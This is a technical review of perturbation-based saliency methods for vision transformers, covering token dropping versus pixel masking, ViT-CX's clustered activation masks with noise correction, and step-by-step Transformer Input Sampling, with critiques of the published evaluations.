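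The main evidence for token dropping comes from Jain and colleagues. They compared two models of similar size, ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and ViT-S (22 million), both trained on ImageNet with the same basic augmentation (random crops and flips). They removed 16 by 16 pixel patches from 10,000 validation images in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For ResNet-50 they painted the patches black, and for ViT-S they dropped the tokens. The salience ranking came from a ResNet-50 gradient map and was the same for both models.

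When half of each image was removed at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S still predicted the 1,000 classes about equally often. ResNet-50's prediction for an image also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, while ViT-S's prediction usually stayed the same even after large parts of the image were removed.

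Jain and colleagues checked whether the new answers made sense by measuring how close each was to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the image removed, ResNet-50's new answers were mostly unrelated to the old ones. ViT-S tended to move to a related class, as when it changed "flatworm" to "sea slug".

They then tested how this affects a saliency method. They ran LIME with 1,000 masked images per map, using eight fill colours made by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1, and measured how far the top-ranked patches agreed for each of the 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random maps would. With dropped tokens, the agreement on ViT-S was perfect because there is no colour to vary. Dropping tokens therefore removes one arbitrary choice, but the perfect agreement doesn't show that the maps are correct.

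The top-k ablation test is more informative. It removes the $k$ highest-ranked patches and checks whether the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 and ViT-S, using four rankings for each model: its own LIME map, a map from the same architecture trained with another random seed, a map from the other architecture, and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four rankings led to changed predictions at about the same rate, so the test didn't distinguish the model's own map from a random ranking. On ViT-S, removing patches by the model's own map changed predictions fastest, followed by the map from the second seed, while the ResNet-50 map and the random ranking had little effect.

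Retraining supports the same explanation. Jain and colleagues retrained both models with half the patches removed from each training image. The new ResNet-50 kept its predictions with many more patches removed, and the ablation test could now distinguish its maps. The new ViT-S behaved much like the old one. They conclude that a vision transformer doesn't need retraining before a masking method can use it.

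This comparison changes both the architecture and the way patches are removed. An experiment in the appendix separates the two effects by running ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. ViT-S still had much less missingness bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures (class distribution, changed predictions and WordNet similarity), and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. So part of the advantage that the main experiments seem to show for token dropping comes from the transformer itself.

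### Half an image is still an unusual input

A standard classifier has never seen 98 tokens during training. Leaving out the black squares doesn't change that.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) gave an early measurement of how well transformers classify images with missing content. Its procedure is called PatchDrop, but it sets pixels to zero and keeps all the tokens. With half the patches black, DeiT-S classified 70% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on complete images to 75.5% with half the patches black and 37% with 90% black.

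Accuracy understates the change, because masking methods use the class score and not just the top label. Naseer and colleagues also correlated the final class token of each masked image with that of the original. For DeiT-B, the correlation was 0.90 with a quarter of the patches blacked out, 0.77 with half and 0.56 with three quarters. They found that transformers lose less accuracy when the black squares match the model's own patches. ViT-L's accuracy dropped markedly when they shifted the squares off the patch grid, and RISE's masks are also misaligned with the grid.

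Covert and colleagues compared several ways to remove patches from the input of ViT-Base classifiers: masking attention before the softmax, masking it after the softmax, zeroing pixels, zeroing tokens, and swapping in patches from other images. They removed random patches and measured the KL divergence between the predictions on the partial and full images. Most methods worked well with less than 25% of the patches missing. Beyond that, the predictions of all models without special training drifted away from the full-image prediction, including those with attention masking.

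Jain and colleagues found that retraining hardly matters for a transformer, but they counted changed labels, while Covert and colleagues measured KL divergence, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. If the probability of "sheep" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the label stays the same, but the KL divergence rises, and so does the importance that a masking method assigns to the missing patches. KL divergence is therefore more relevant to saliency maps. Covert and colleagues also used much smaller datasets: ten ImageNet classes, X-rays of bones and joints, and pet breeds.

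Their remedy was to fine-tune a copy $g$ of the classifier $f$ so that its prediction on a partial image stays close to the original prediction on the full one:

$$\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{S} \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl( f(x) \,\|\, g(x_S) \bigr) \right] .$$

Fine-tuning draws the number of visible patches uniformly from 0 to 196, so the fine-tuned copy of the model trains on nearly empty images as often as on nearly full ones. A perfect copy would output the conditional average that defines $u(S)$. After this fine-tuning, zeroed pixels worked about as well as attention masking. A model trained with black patches can learn to treat them as missing, so token dropping mainly helps with models that haven't had such training.

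The drawback is that the resulting map explains the copy, so even an accurate map can mislead someone debugging the original if the two models rely on different patches. Sridhar and colleagues propose a smaller correction, which freezes the model and trains only a linear layer on its logits to make predictions on masked images match those on clean images. They recommend a separate layer for each fraction of removed patches, because the bias grows with that fraction. On the brain scans, the correction improved LIME and SHAP rankings, as measured by whether the top-ranked patches alone preserve the prediction. A linear layer can undo a general drift towards "healthy", but it can't recover information that the frozen model has lost.

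Later work on faster transformers reports mixed results from dropping patches without retraining. *TinyDrop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 80% less computation with minimal loss of accuracy, but it uses a small model to choose unimportant tokens, so the result doesn't apply to dropping a random half of the image. *Visual-Word Tokenizer* (2024) tested random dropping and measured accuracy on the subgroup of images where a model does worst. That accuracy fell noticeably on Waterbirds and MetaShift, two datasets in which the background is correlated with the label, but not on CelebA, a dataset of faces. The proposed explanation is that random dropping can remove the object and leave the misleading background. If so, average accuracy could stay high even though the class scores on some masks mostly reflect the background.

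Each kept token also carries its position, so a model could in principle work out the shape of the gap. If a mask removes exactly the patches of a giraffe, the remaining positions outline a giraffe. Covert and colleagues found signs of this when they retrained classifiers on images with the most important patches removed. Several rival methods seemed to find more important patches than their own method did. When they retrained without position embeddings, removing the patches chosen by their method caused the fastest initial loss of accuracy, so they attribute the earlier result to the shape of the gaps.

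Unlike an ordinary classifier, those classifiers had the chance to learn from gaps. Naseer and colleagues also found that transformers keep much of their accuracy when the patches are shuffled, which suggests they don't depend heavily on layout. The leak is therefore probably small for a standard model. It deserves more attention when masks follow the outlines of objects, as masks made from activations can, than when masks are random.

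Dropping patches also changes the scale of the attention weights. If a token attends equally to all tokens, cutting their number from 197 to 99 raises each weight from about 0.005 to 0.010, including the class token's weight on itself. TIS keeps the same number of tokens in every mask, so this shift affects all its masks alike. When the number varies between masks, the shift is mixed with the effect of the missing patches.

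### Which models allow it

Token dropping suits models like ViT and DeiT, in which each patch becomes one token and every token can attend to every other. Englebert and colleagues note that TIS doesn't apply directly to hierarchical transformers such as Swin. Swin computes attention within small windows of the grid and merges blocks of 2 by 2 neighbouring tokens between stages. If one token of a block is missing, the merging step needs some value in its place. If a whole window is missing, its softmax has nothing to sum over. Replacing patches with fill values still works, and Naseer and colleagues found Swin much more robust than ResNet-50 to black patches.

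Overlapping patches and convolutional layers before the transformer cause a less obvious problem. The model still runs on the shorter sequence, but a token next to the gap may already contain information from pixels in the removed region.

Some models have no class token and average the final patch tokens instead. After physical deletion, this average already includes only the kept tokens. With attention masking, the removed tokens still have final states, which contain information from the patches that should be absent. The program has to leave those states out of the average and divide by the number of kept tokens, not by 196.

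One version of DeiT adds a distillation token, a second learned token whose own classification head learns from a teacher network's predictions. This token must stay in the sequence with the class token, so patch numbering starts one place later than in a model with only a class token. An off-by-one error would delete the distillation token and shift the map by one patch. The score being explained should combine the two heads in the same way as the model's normal predictions.

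Some newer models add register tokens, which are learned tokens meant to store information about the whole image. They don't correspond to any patch either, so they should all stay. In models without them, some patch tokens can take on a similar role. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes such artifact tokens in CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that matches images with text. There, they draw the class token's attention away from the image features. Replacing them with nearby normal tokens in the final layers raised the share of correct first results in one image–text retrieval test from 35.3% to 37.5%. Artifact tokens form inside the network, after TIS drops tokens, so dropping a patch that would have become one may change the class score for reasons unrelated to what the patch shows.

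One test catches most of these errors. It runs the model twice with the same patches dropped, painting random colours over those patches in the image before the second run. If the class score changes by more than rounding error, information from the removed patches is still reaching the output.

### Finding spurious cues one token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use token dropping to find images that a model classifies by something other than the object. Their method is occlusion without a fill value, where $\Delta_k$ is the fall in the probability of the correct class when token $k$ is dropped. It then compares the tokens outside the annotated box around the object with those inside it:

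$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{mean of } \Delta_k \text{ inside the box}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{maximum of } \Delta_k \text{ outside}}{\text{maximum of } \Delta_k \text{ inside}} .$$

TSI stands for token spuriosity index. A value above 1 means that the tokens outside the box have more influence.

Kang and colleagues argue that dropping a token keeps the input within the model's natural input space. This is reasonable for one missing token, since Covert and colleagues saw only small changes when they removed less than a quarter of the patches. The argument doesn't extend to TIS, which drops half of the tokens.

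They compared three versions of ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet validation set. One had ordinary supervised training, and the other two were first trained on unlabelled images, one with DINO and one with MAE. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly and whose box covered at most 160 tokens, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. All three have the same architecture, so the training method affects how much a model relies on the surroundings. In some images with high scores, the most influential tokens lay on a watermark. In mammograms, the method revealed cases in which models trained to classify breast masses relied on tissue outside the breast.

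For all three models, the classes with the highest M-TSI were space bar, puck and ping-pong ball. These objects may fill only one patch, so the models plausibly recognise them from their surroundings. But M-TSI also tends to be higher for small objects for a statistical reason. If the box covers 10 tokens, the index compares the largest of 186 values outside the box with the largest of 10 inside it, and the larger group is more likely to contain an extreme value by chance. For the supervised model, the mean M-TSI was 0.88 for boxes of up to 40 tokens and 0.51 for boxes of 121 to 160. A-TSI, which uses averages, rose from 0.37 to 0.64 between the same groups. Kang and colleagues interpret the higher M-TSI as a sign that the index detects spurious cues better when objects are small, but the difference in group size could explain part of the pattern.

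Like any form of occlusion, the method can miss redundant evidence, such as grass that covers a hundred patches, so a low index doesn't rule out reliance on the background. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the box is only a stand-in for the relevant features and that they haven't validated the index against known spurious correlations.

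## ViT-CX: pixel masks taken from the model's patch representations

RISE draws its masks without looking at the image, so a mask that happens to outline the object is very rare. Score-CAM, a method from 2020 for convolutional networks, takes its masks from the network itself. A layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps, each of which records where in the image one learned filter responded. Score-CAM enlarges every map to the size of the image, scales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by the result. Pixels stay visible where the map is high and fade out where it is low. The network then classifies the masked image. If $f$ is the class score, $X$ the image, $M_i$ mask $i$, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel, the saliency of pixel $j$ is

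$$S(j) = \sum_i f(X \odot M_i)\, M_i(j) .$$

Like Grad-CAM, Score-CAM combines activation maps into a weighted sum, but its weights come from forward passes instead of gradients.

### Score-CAM on a vision transformer

A vision transformer's patch tokens can substitute for convolutional feature maps, which it lacks. Each token in ViT-Base is a vector of 768 numbers. Taking the number at one position in this vector from all 196 patch tokens gives a 14 by 14 activation map, so there are 768 maps.

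Xie and colleagues applied Score-CAM, which makes masks from the model's own activations, directly to vision transformers and got poor results. On ViT-B/16, it had a deletion score of 0.291, an insertion score of 0.471 and a pointing game accuracy of 48.9%. RISE, which uses random masks, did better on all three, with 0.234, 0.581 and 73.3%. It also beat Score-CAM on DeiT-B and Swin-B.

The transfer didn't fail on every image. On a photograph of a vine snake, Score-CAM scored almost the same as ViT-CX, the method Xie and colleagues developed from it (deletion 0.108 against 0.106, insertion 0.598 against 0.603). On a dogsled image, Score-CAM's deletion score was much worse, at 0.698 against 0.078 for ViT-CX.

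Some of Score-CAM's weakness is common to transformers and CNNs. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) tested it on both and found average insertion scores mostly between 0.63 and 0.78, while iGOS++, which finds its masks by optimization, reached 0.90 to 0.97 on the same networks. But Xie and colleagues identify two problems that are worse in vision transformers. Masked areas can leave misleading shapes, and coverage bias often distorts the map. ViT-CX corrects both problems and reduces the number of masks.

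### From 768 activation maps to about 63 masks

ViT-CX, which Xie and colleagues published at IJCAI in 2023, first runs the model on the whole image. It takes the patch tokens after the self-attention step of a chosen layer, normally the last one in ViT-B and DeiT-B, arranges them in a 14 by 14 grid, and separates the grid into 768 activation maps. It then enlarges each map to 224 by 224 pixels and scales it so that its values range from 0 to 1.

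After scaling, each mask keeps the pixels where its map is high and hides those where it is low. Some maps are high on the background and low on the object, so their masks hide the object the model is supposed to recognize. These masks can still be useful, because a low class score when only the background is visible is evidence that the object matters.

ViT-CX makes its masks from patch tokens that can no longer affect the class score. In ViT-B, the class token collects information from the patch tokens for the last time in the final self-attention step, and ViT-CX uses the patch tokens that come out of that step. These tokens can still follow the outlines of objects because the residual connection carries information from earlier layers.

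Many of the 768 masks look alike. Xie and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{Sim}(i,k) = \frac{M_i \cdot M_k}{\lVert M_i \rVert \, \lVert M_k \rVert} ,$$

which is 1 when two masks have the same pattern up to a constant factor. Averaged over all pairs of masks and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it was 0.92 for ViT-B/16. Masks from the convolutional network ResNet50 were much more varied.

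A cosine similarity of 0.92 is weak evidence that masks are near-duplicates, because mask values are never negative and even unrelated masks therefore have a high similarity. Two unrelated masks have a similarity of about 0.75 if their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 0.92 if their values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. ViT-CX's results hardly change when it merges similar masks, which is better evidence of redundancy.

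ViT-CX merges the masks by agglomerative clustering. Every mask starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It stops when no two clusters are within a distance of 0.1. ViT-CX then averages the masks in each cluster into one. The number of clusters depends on the image, averaging 63 for ViT-B (standard deviation 11) and 70 for DeiT-B (standard deviation 12).

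Clustering also changes how much weight each pattern gets. If 400 of the 768 maps show roughly the same pattern and one shows another, then without clustering the sum over all masks includes the common pattern 400 times. After clustering, each pattern contributes one mask.

### The goldfish that remains visible as a hole

Multiplying an image by a mask turns all the hidden pixels black, which can leave the outline of the hidden object visible. Xie and colleagues give the example of a goldfish photograph, which ViT-B/16 classified as "goldfish" with a probability of 0.998. A mask that hid the fish and kept the background removed the fish's colour and texture but left its shape, and the probability fell only to 0.973. Score-CAM would use 0.973 as the mask's weight and credit the background with nearly all of the prediction.

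A different mask for the same photograph kept the fish and hid the background. The class probability with this mask was 0.994, nearly the same as with the mask that hid the fish.

ViT-CX adds random noise to the hidden pixels. The noise for mask $i$ is

$$\epsilon_i = (1 - M_i) \odot Z ,$$

where $Z$ contains an independent random value for each pixel and colour channel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The factor $1 - M_i$ applies the noise in full where the mask hides the image and not at all where it keeps the image. With noise, the probability for the mask that hid the fish dropped from 0.973 to 0.005, while the probability for the mask that kept the fish only changed from 0.994 to 0.981.

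Xie and colleagues explain that noise corrupts the information in the uniform area, and they suggest that the artefact may come from the transformer's strong ability to recognize shapes. The shape explanation is less certain, because faint noise preserves the fish shape by leaving the border between the hole and the background in place. The noise might instead work by giving the hole a texture that the model associates with something other than a goldfish, and the example fits both explanations.

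### Taking the noise back out of the score

Noise can also lower the class score by itself, even when nothing is hidden. ViT-CX therefore scores each mask with

$$s_i = f(X \odot M_i + \epsilon_i) + \bigl[\, f(X) - f(X + \epsilon_i) \,\bigr] .$$

The term before the bracket is the class score of the masked image with noise in its hidden areas. The bracket is the drop in class score when the same noise is added to the complete image. Adding this drop back is meant to leave only the effect of hiding pixels.

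For the mask that hid the goldfish, the complete image with noise had a probability of 0.991, so the corrected score is 0.005 + (0.998 − 0.991) = 0.012. For the mask that kept the fish, the corrected score is 0.981 + (0.998 − 0.986) = 0.993. Without the correction, the two masks had weights of 0.973 and 0.994.

In this example the bracketed term hardly matters, because noise has almost no effect on the complete image. It matters more when the model is sensitive to noise, but it assumes that noise lowers the scores of the masked and complete images equally. Suppose noise lowers the complete image's score from 0.95 to 0.75, and the masked image's score from 0.30 to 0.25. The corrected score is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, well above the masked image's noise-free score of 0.30. A masked image that scored 0.90 with noise would get 1.10, so $s_i$ is not a probability. Masks that hide more also add more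 noise, which could give them a larger correction.

The last step adds up the clustered masks, weighted by $s_i$, and applies the coverage correction derived earlier. Computing each $s_i$ takes two model runs, one on the masked image and one on the complete image with noise. An explanation with 63 masks therefore takes 127 runs, including one on the original image. Merging the masks takes extra time but no further runs.

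ViT-CX masks pixels and leaves all the tokens in the sequence, so it also works on hierarchical transformers such as Swin, which can't easily drop tokens. For Swin-B, Xie and colleagues took the activation maps from the end of the second-to-last stage, which has a finer grid than the last, and lowered the clustering distance to 0.05. This left 95 masks on average. On Swin-B, ViT-CX had a deletion score of 0.271 and a pointing game accuracy of 92.3%, compared with 0.416 and 75.1% for RISE.

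### What each part contributes

Xie and colleagues tested the parts of ViT-CX on DeiT-B by replacing or removing them. In the table, "noise" means the whole corrected score $s_i$, and variants without it use the plain class score of the masked image.

| Masks | Noise | Coverage correction | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
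| About 70, clustered | yes | yes | 0.211 | 0.802 | 86.93% | 1.15 |
| All 768 | yes | yes | 0.232 | 0.810 | 85.52% | 8.23 |
| 5,000 random | yes | yes | 0.323 | 0.734 | 75.12% | 77.78 |
| About 70, clustered | no | yes | 0.281 | 0.742 | 77.78% | 0.98 |
| About 70, clustered | yes | no | 0.303 | 0.727 | 74.37% | 1.12 |
| About 70, clustered | no | no | 0.339 | 0.686 | 67.56% | 0.95 |

Clustering makes ViT-CX about seven times faster, with slightly better deletion and pointing game results and slightly worse insertion. The two corrections have much larger effects on these metrics. Compared with using neither, adding noise alone raises pointing game accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and coverage correction alone raises it by 10.2. Together they raise it by 19.4, slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. Deletion and insertion follow the same pattern, so the corrections seem to solve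 mostly separate problems.

No variant keeps the noise but leaves out the bracket that compensates for it, so the corrected score's improvement could come entirely from the noise, as it does in the goldfish example.

The table also lacks a variant with all 768 masks and neither correction. That variant should be close to Score-CAM, which had a deletion score of 0.439 and a pointing game accuracy of 50.1% on DeiT-B. The clustered masks without corrections did much better, at 0.339 and 67.6%. Clustering may therefore improve the maps a lot without the corrections, even though it makes little difference with both. This may be because merging near-duplicates already evens out some of the coverage. But the Score-CAM baseline may also differ from ViT-CX in other ways, so confirming the effect of clustering would require testing the missing variant.

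Small differences in the deletion column, such as that between 0.211 and 0.232, could easily depend on the fill value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared saliency methods on a vision transformer with nine fill values and 6,000 explanations, and found that the deletion ranking depended too much on the fill value to be reliable. Insertion was only slightly more stable. The two corrections have larger effects, which also appear in the pointing game, a test that doesn't need a fill value.

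### Activation masks against random masks

In the table, 70 activation masks beat 5,000 random ones on every measure. This doesn't show that the advantage comes from the model's activations, because the random masks also differ in number, and probably in how finely they divide the image and how much of it they leave visible. A better control would keep these properties the same, for example with activation masks from a different photograph. If those worked nearly as well, the shape of the masks would matter more than what the model had represented about the image being explained.

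Activation masks also need the corrections more than random masks do. In Xie and colleagues' main comparison on DeiT-B, RISE had an insertion score of 0.759 and a pointing game accuracy of 71.8%. The clustered masks without corrections did worse on both (0.686 and 67.6%) and better only on deletion (0.339 against 0.366). This makes sense, since a mask that follows an object's outline can leave a recognizable silhouette, while a random mask rarely does. Following outlines makes activation masks efficient, but it also causes the artefact that the noise has to remove.

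Englebert and colleagues independently tested ViT-CX by running Xie and colleagues' released code on DeiT-Base and comparing it with RISE, which used 4,000 masks. ViT-CX had the better deletion score with all four fill values, for example 0.20 against 0.25 with the mean colour. But RISE had the better insertion score with three of them (0.55 against 0.51 with the mean colour), and the two methods tied with blur. RISE also scored higher on the pointing game, 0.766 to 0.700. On ViT-Base, RISE had the better deletion score with the mean colour and random fill, and ViT-CX had the better score with black and blur.

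Englebert and colleagues' pointing game results are hard to reconcile with those of Xie and colleagues. The two groups report similar scores for RISE, at 0.718 and 0.766 on DeiT and 0.733 and 0.753 on ViT. But ViT-CX scored 0.869 and 0.864 in Xie and colleagues' tests and only 0.700 on both models in Englebert and colleagues'. Both groups used random samples of 5,000 ImageNet images. Differences in model weights or image selection might explain part of the gap, but it's difficult to see why they would affect ViT-CX so much more than RISE.

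RISE's random masks also gave more stable maps than ViT-CX's masks. Englebert and colleagues measured max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map when small perturbations are added to the image. On DeiT, it was 0.011 for RISE and 0.173 for ViT-CX. RISE's masks don't depend on the image. In ViT-CX, a small change to the image can alter the activations and how they cluster, which may produce a different set of masks.

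The best-supported advantage of activation masks is therefore that they need far fewer runs. On DeiT they also improved deletion in both groups' tests, but the groups' results conflict on whether they improved insertion or localization.

### What "causal" refers to

Xie and colleagues call $s_i$ a causal impact score, and the "CX" in ViT-CX is short for "CausalX". The method is causal in the sense that it changes the input, by hiding some pixels and adding noise, then runs the model again and observes the class score. This is stronger evidence than an attention weight, which shows only how the model combined its tokens in a single run.

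The score measures the combined effect of the missing pixels, the added noise and the shape created by the mask. Each score applies to a whole mask, so it can't separate the effects of patches that always appear together.

ViT-CX changes only the input image, not the values inside the model. Suppose the 300th activation map produces a mask with a score of 0.99. This shows that the pixels kept by the mask are enough for a high class score, but not that the model uses the 300th number in its patch tokens to recognize the class. In ViT-B with masks from the last layer, the model can't be using that number at the point where ViT-CX reads it, because nothing from there reaches the class token. Testing whether an internal value matters would require changing it during a run while keeping the image the same.

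## Transformer Input Sampling, step by step

TIS takes its masks from the model's activations, as ViT-CX does, but applies them to tokens instead of pixels. Englebert and colleagues compare this with masked autoencoders, transformers that learn to reconstruct images from a fraction of their tokens. Jain and colleagues had already used transformers' ability to work with missing tokens to produce explanations a year earlier, when they ran LIME with dropped tokens, although Englebert and colleagues write that they knew of no earlier example. The new part of TIS is how it chooses the tokens to keep.

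### One image from start to finish

For one image and ViT-Base, TIS goes through these steps:

1. Turn the patches into tokens and add the position embeddings. This gives a 196 by 768 matrix $T$.
2. Run all the tokens and the class token through the encoder once, and store the 196 patch tokens after every layer. Side by side, the 12 stored matrices form a matrix $A$ with 196 rows and 12 × 768 = 9,216 columns. Each column is one activation map.
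3. Sort the 9,216 columns into 1,024 groups with K-means clustering, and replace each group with its average, called a centroid. This gives a 196 by 1,024 matrix $K$.
4. In every column of $K$, replace the 98 highest values with 1 and the rest with 0. The columns of the resulting matrix $M$ are the masks.
5. For each mask, take the 98 marked rows of $T$, put the class token in front, and run these 99 tokens through the encoder and the classification head. Record the probability of the target class after the softmax.
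6. Give each patch the average of these probabilities over the masks that kept it.
7. Arrange the 196 averages in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation.

In pseudocode:

```
T = patch_tokens(image) + position_embeddings     # 196 x 768
x = [class_token, T]
A = []
for layer in encoder:
    x = layer(x)
    A.append(patch rows of x)
A = join(A, side by side)                         # 196 x 9216
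K = kmeans(columns of A, groups=1024)             # 196 x 1024
M = 1 for the 98 largest entries per column of K, else 0
for i in 1..1024:
    kept = rows of T where M[:, i] is 1           # 98 x 768
    s[i] = softmax(head(encoder([class_token, kept])))[target]
scores = (M @ s) / (row sums of M)                # 196
return enlarge(grid(scores, 14, 14), 224, 224)
```

Step 6 computes the coverage-corrected average from the earlier sections. Below, $\mathrm{TIS}(j)$ stands for its value at patch $j$.

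In step 5, the kept tokens come from $T$, not $A$, so every masked run starts from tokens that contain no information from the removed patches. The deep activations only determine which patches appear together.

### Six patches and three masks

Suppose an image has six patches, and TIS makes three masks that each keep three patches. With these masks, the model gives the target class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

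| Patch | Centroid 1 | Centroid 2 | Centroid 3 | Kept by | Sum of probabilities | TIS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.9 | masks 1 and 2 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | −1.1 | masks 1 and 2 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | mask 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | mask 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | masks 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | mask 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

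Patches 3 and 5 have the same sum, but patch 5's sum comes from two masks, so the coverage correction halves its score. Patches 1 and 2 tie because they are in the same two masks.

Patch 3 ranks first because the only mask that includes it happened to be the best one. It got into that mask because its centroid value of 0.6 was just above patch 4's 0.5. If the two values had been swapped, patch 3 would have been in no mask, and patch 4 would have scored 0.5 instead of 0.1. A small difference in centroid values can therefore change the scores a lot, though with 1,024 masks such accidents mostly average out.

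### Grouping channels instead of patches

Grouping the columns of $A$ with K-means gives overlapping masks. Each of the 1,024 masks keeps 98 of the 196 patches, so a patch appears in 512 masks on average, with varying sets of other patches. K-means could also group the rows, which would sort patches with similar tokens into regions. Each patch would then belong to exactly one region, and if each mask kept one region, each patch would appear in only one mask.

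Each centroid represents nine columns on average. Many of these columns should be near-duplicates. Each layer adds its result to the token instead of replacing it, so a channel can look much the same from one layer to the next.

K-means looks for the groups that minimize

$$\sum_{g=1}^{1024} \; \sum_{a \in C_g} \lVert a - k_g \rVert^2 ,$$

where $a$ is a column of $A$, $C_g$ is a group of columns, and $k_g$ is their average. Englebert and colleagues' formula applies it to the columns of $A$ as they are, so the result depends on the level and size of the activations as well as their pattern. For two columns $a$ and $b$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the squared distance splits into

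$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 196\,(\bar a - \bar b)^2 + \lVert (a - \bar a) - (b - \bar b) \rVert^2 .$$

Only the second part can affect which patches have the highest values. If $b$ is $a$ with 1 added everywhere, the two columns give the same mask, but their squared distance is 196. Two columns might instead have the same mean and vary by only 0.1 above and below it, in exactly opposite patterns. Their masks would be complementary, but their squared distance would be only 196 × 0.2² = 7.84. K-means would more readily merge the second pair, whose average would have the same value at every patch.

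As a result, TIS may run the same mask more than once, giving that mask extra weight in the average, and weak but distinct patterns may disappear. Giving every column the same mean and spread before clustering would make the groups depend only on pattern. ViT-CX partly avoids the problem by scaling its maps before clustering and using cosine distance.

K-means also usually involves randomness, because it starts from randomly chosen centroids and may stop at a suboptimal solution. Two runs of TIS on the same image can therefore use different masks.

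### Half the patches, each kept whole

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) used graded masks, arguing that a binary mask may not be a reasonable choice when the interest is in a region rather than a single pixel. Token dropping doesn't allow graded masks, because each token is either kept or removed.

A binary mask avoids giving the model dimmed or partly hidden patches, but it ignores how large the differences in activation are. A nearly flat centroid therefore produces as sharp a mask as a centroid that is high on an object and low elsewhere, even though only small differences determine which patches are kept.

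TIS also keeps exactly 98 patches in every mask, regardless of the threshold at which an activation map naturally separates object from background. If a centroid picks out a bird that covers 30 patches, the mask includes the bird and 68 other patches. If the object covers 150 patches, every mask hides at least 52 of them. TIS masks therefore cannot show a small object alone or a large object whole, whereas ViT-CX's graded masks can do both.

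Keeping the same number of tokens in every mask makes the class scores easier to compare, because no mask gets a higher score just for showing more of the image. All sequences also have the same length, so the model can process them in batches without padding. Later sections cover how the number of masks or tokens affects quality and computation.

Although every mask has the same size, a patch with high values in many channels can be in most of the masks, while another is in only a few. The earlier caution about ranking patches by their average score when coverage is unequal therefore applies to TIS. Without further model runs, TIS could also rank each patch by the difference in average score between the masks that kept it and those that removed it.

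### The same masks for every class

TIS makes its masks from the model's activations, so they depend on the image but not on the class being explained. Each masked run produces probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A program that stores these probabilities in a 1,024 by 1,000 matrix can compute a map for every class without running the model again.

The maps for different classes therefore differ only in how they weight the masks. In the earlier photograph of several sheep, the map for "cow" can pick out the black sheep only if some masks keep it and remove the others. If the model's channels respond to all the sheep alike, the masks won't separate them. An optimizer that searched for a separate set of patches for each class wouldn't have this limitation, but it would have to start again for every class.

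### Patches that share their masks

Exact ties, like those in the six-patch example, should be rare with 1,024 masks. Near ties are a more realistic problem. Suppose two patches each appear in 512 masks and share 500 of them. The shared masks add the same amount to both scores, so only the other 24 can separate the patches:

$$\mathrm{TIS}(1) - \mathrm{TIS}(2) = \frac{12}{512}\,\bigl(\bar{s}_{\text{only 1}} - \bar{s}_{\text{only 2}}\bigr) .$$

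Here $\bar{s}_{\text{only 1}}$ is the mean class score over the 12 masks that keep patch 1 without patch 2, and $\bar{s}_{\text{only 2}}$ is the mean over the masks that keep patch 2 without patch 1. Even if the first mean is 1 and the second is 0, the two patches' scores differ by only 0.023. The map would show the patches in almost the same colour, although the class score depended entirely on one of them.

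Englebert and colleagues describe TIS as more expressive than most other methods because it often highlights the whole object in graded intensity. In the map for a photograph of a Maltese dog, the head is brightest, the body is dimmer and the background is dark. The model may use the body less than the head. But if most masks that keep the head also keep the body, the body would get a fairly high score even if the model didn't use it at all. We can't tell from the map alone which explanation is right. Dropping only the body's tokens and running the model again would be a direct check.

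### What access TIS needs

TIS needs the model's activations to make its masks and a changed forward pass to remove patches, so it is not a black-box method. Random masks would remove the need for activations, and applying the masks to pixels would remove the need for a changed forward pass. TIS differs from RISE in both its masks and how it removes patches, so a better score for TIS doesn't show which difference helped.

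### Does a deep token still stand for its patch?

Step 4 assumes that a high value in row 57 of $A$ relates to patch 57. This is true by construction before the first layer. After that, every token receives information from all the others, so row 57 could in principle come to represent something else.

Englebert and colleagues argue that tokens keep their location up to the end of the model because of the residual connections. They rely on a 2021 paper by Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* measured how much of each token came through the residual connection and how much the layer added. In ViT-B/16, the layers' contributions to the patch tokens were relatively large in the first half of the network, but in the second half the patch tokens came mainly through the residual connection. The output of self-attention before this connection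 depended much less on the patch at the same position.

Raghu and colleagues also compared individual tokens from the last layer with patches of the input image, using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same images. Interior tokens were most similar to their own patch, while edge tokens were also similar to other edge patches. For TIS, this could mean that some masks keep or remove much of the border as a group, so that border patches share scores.

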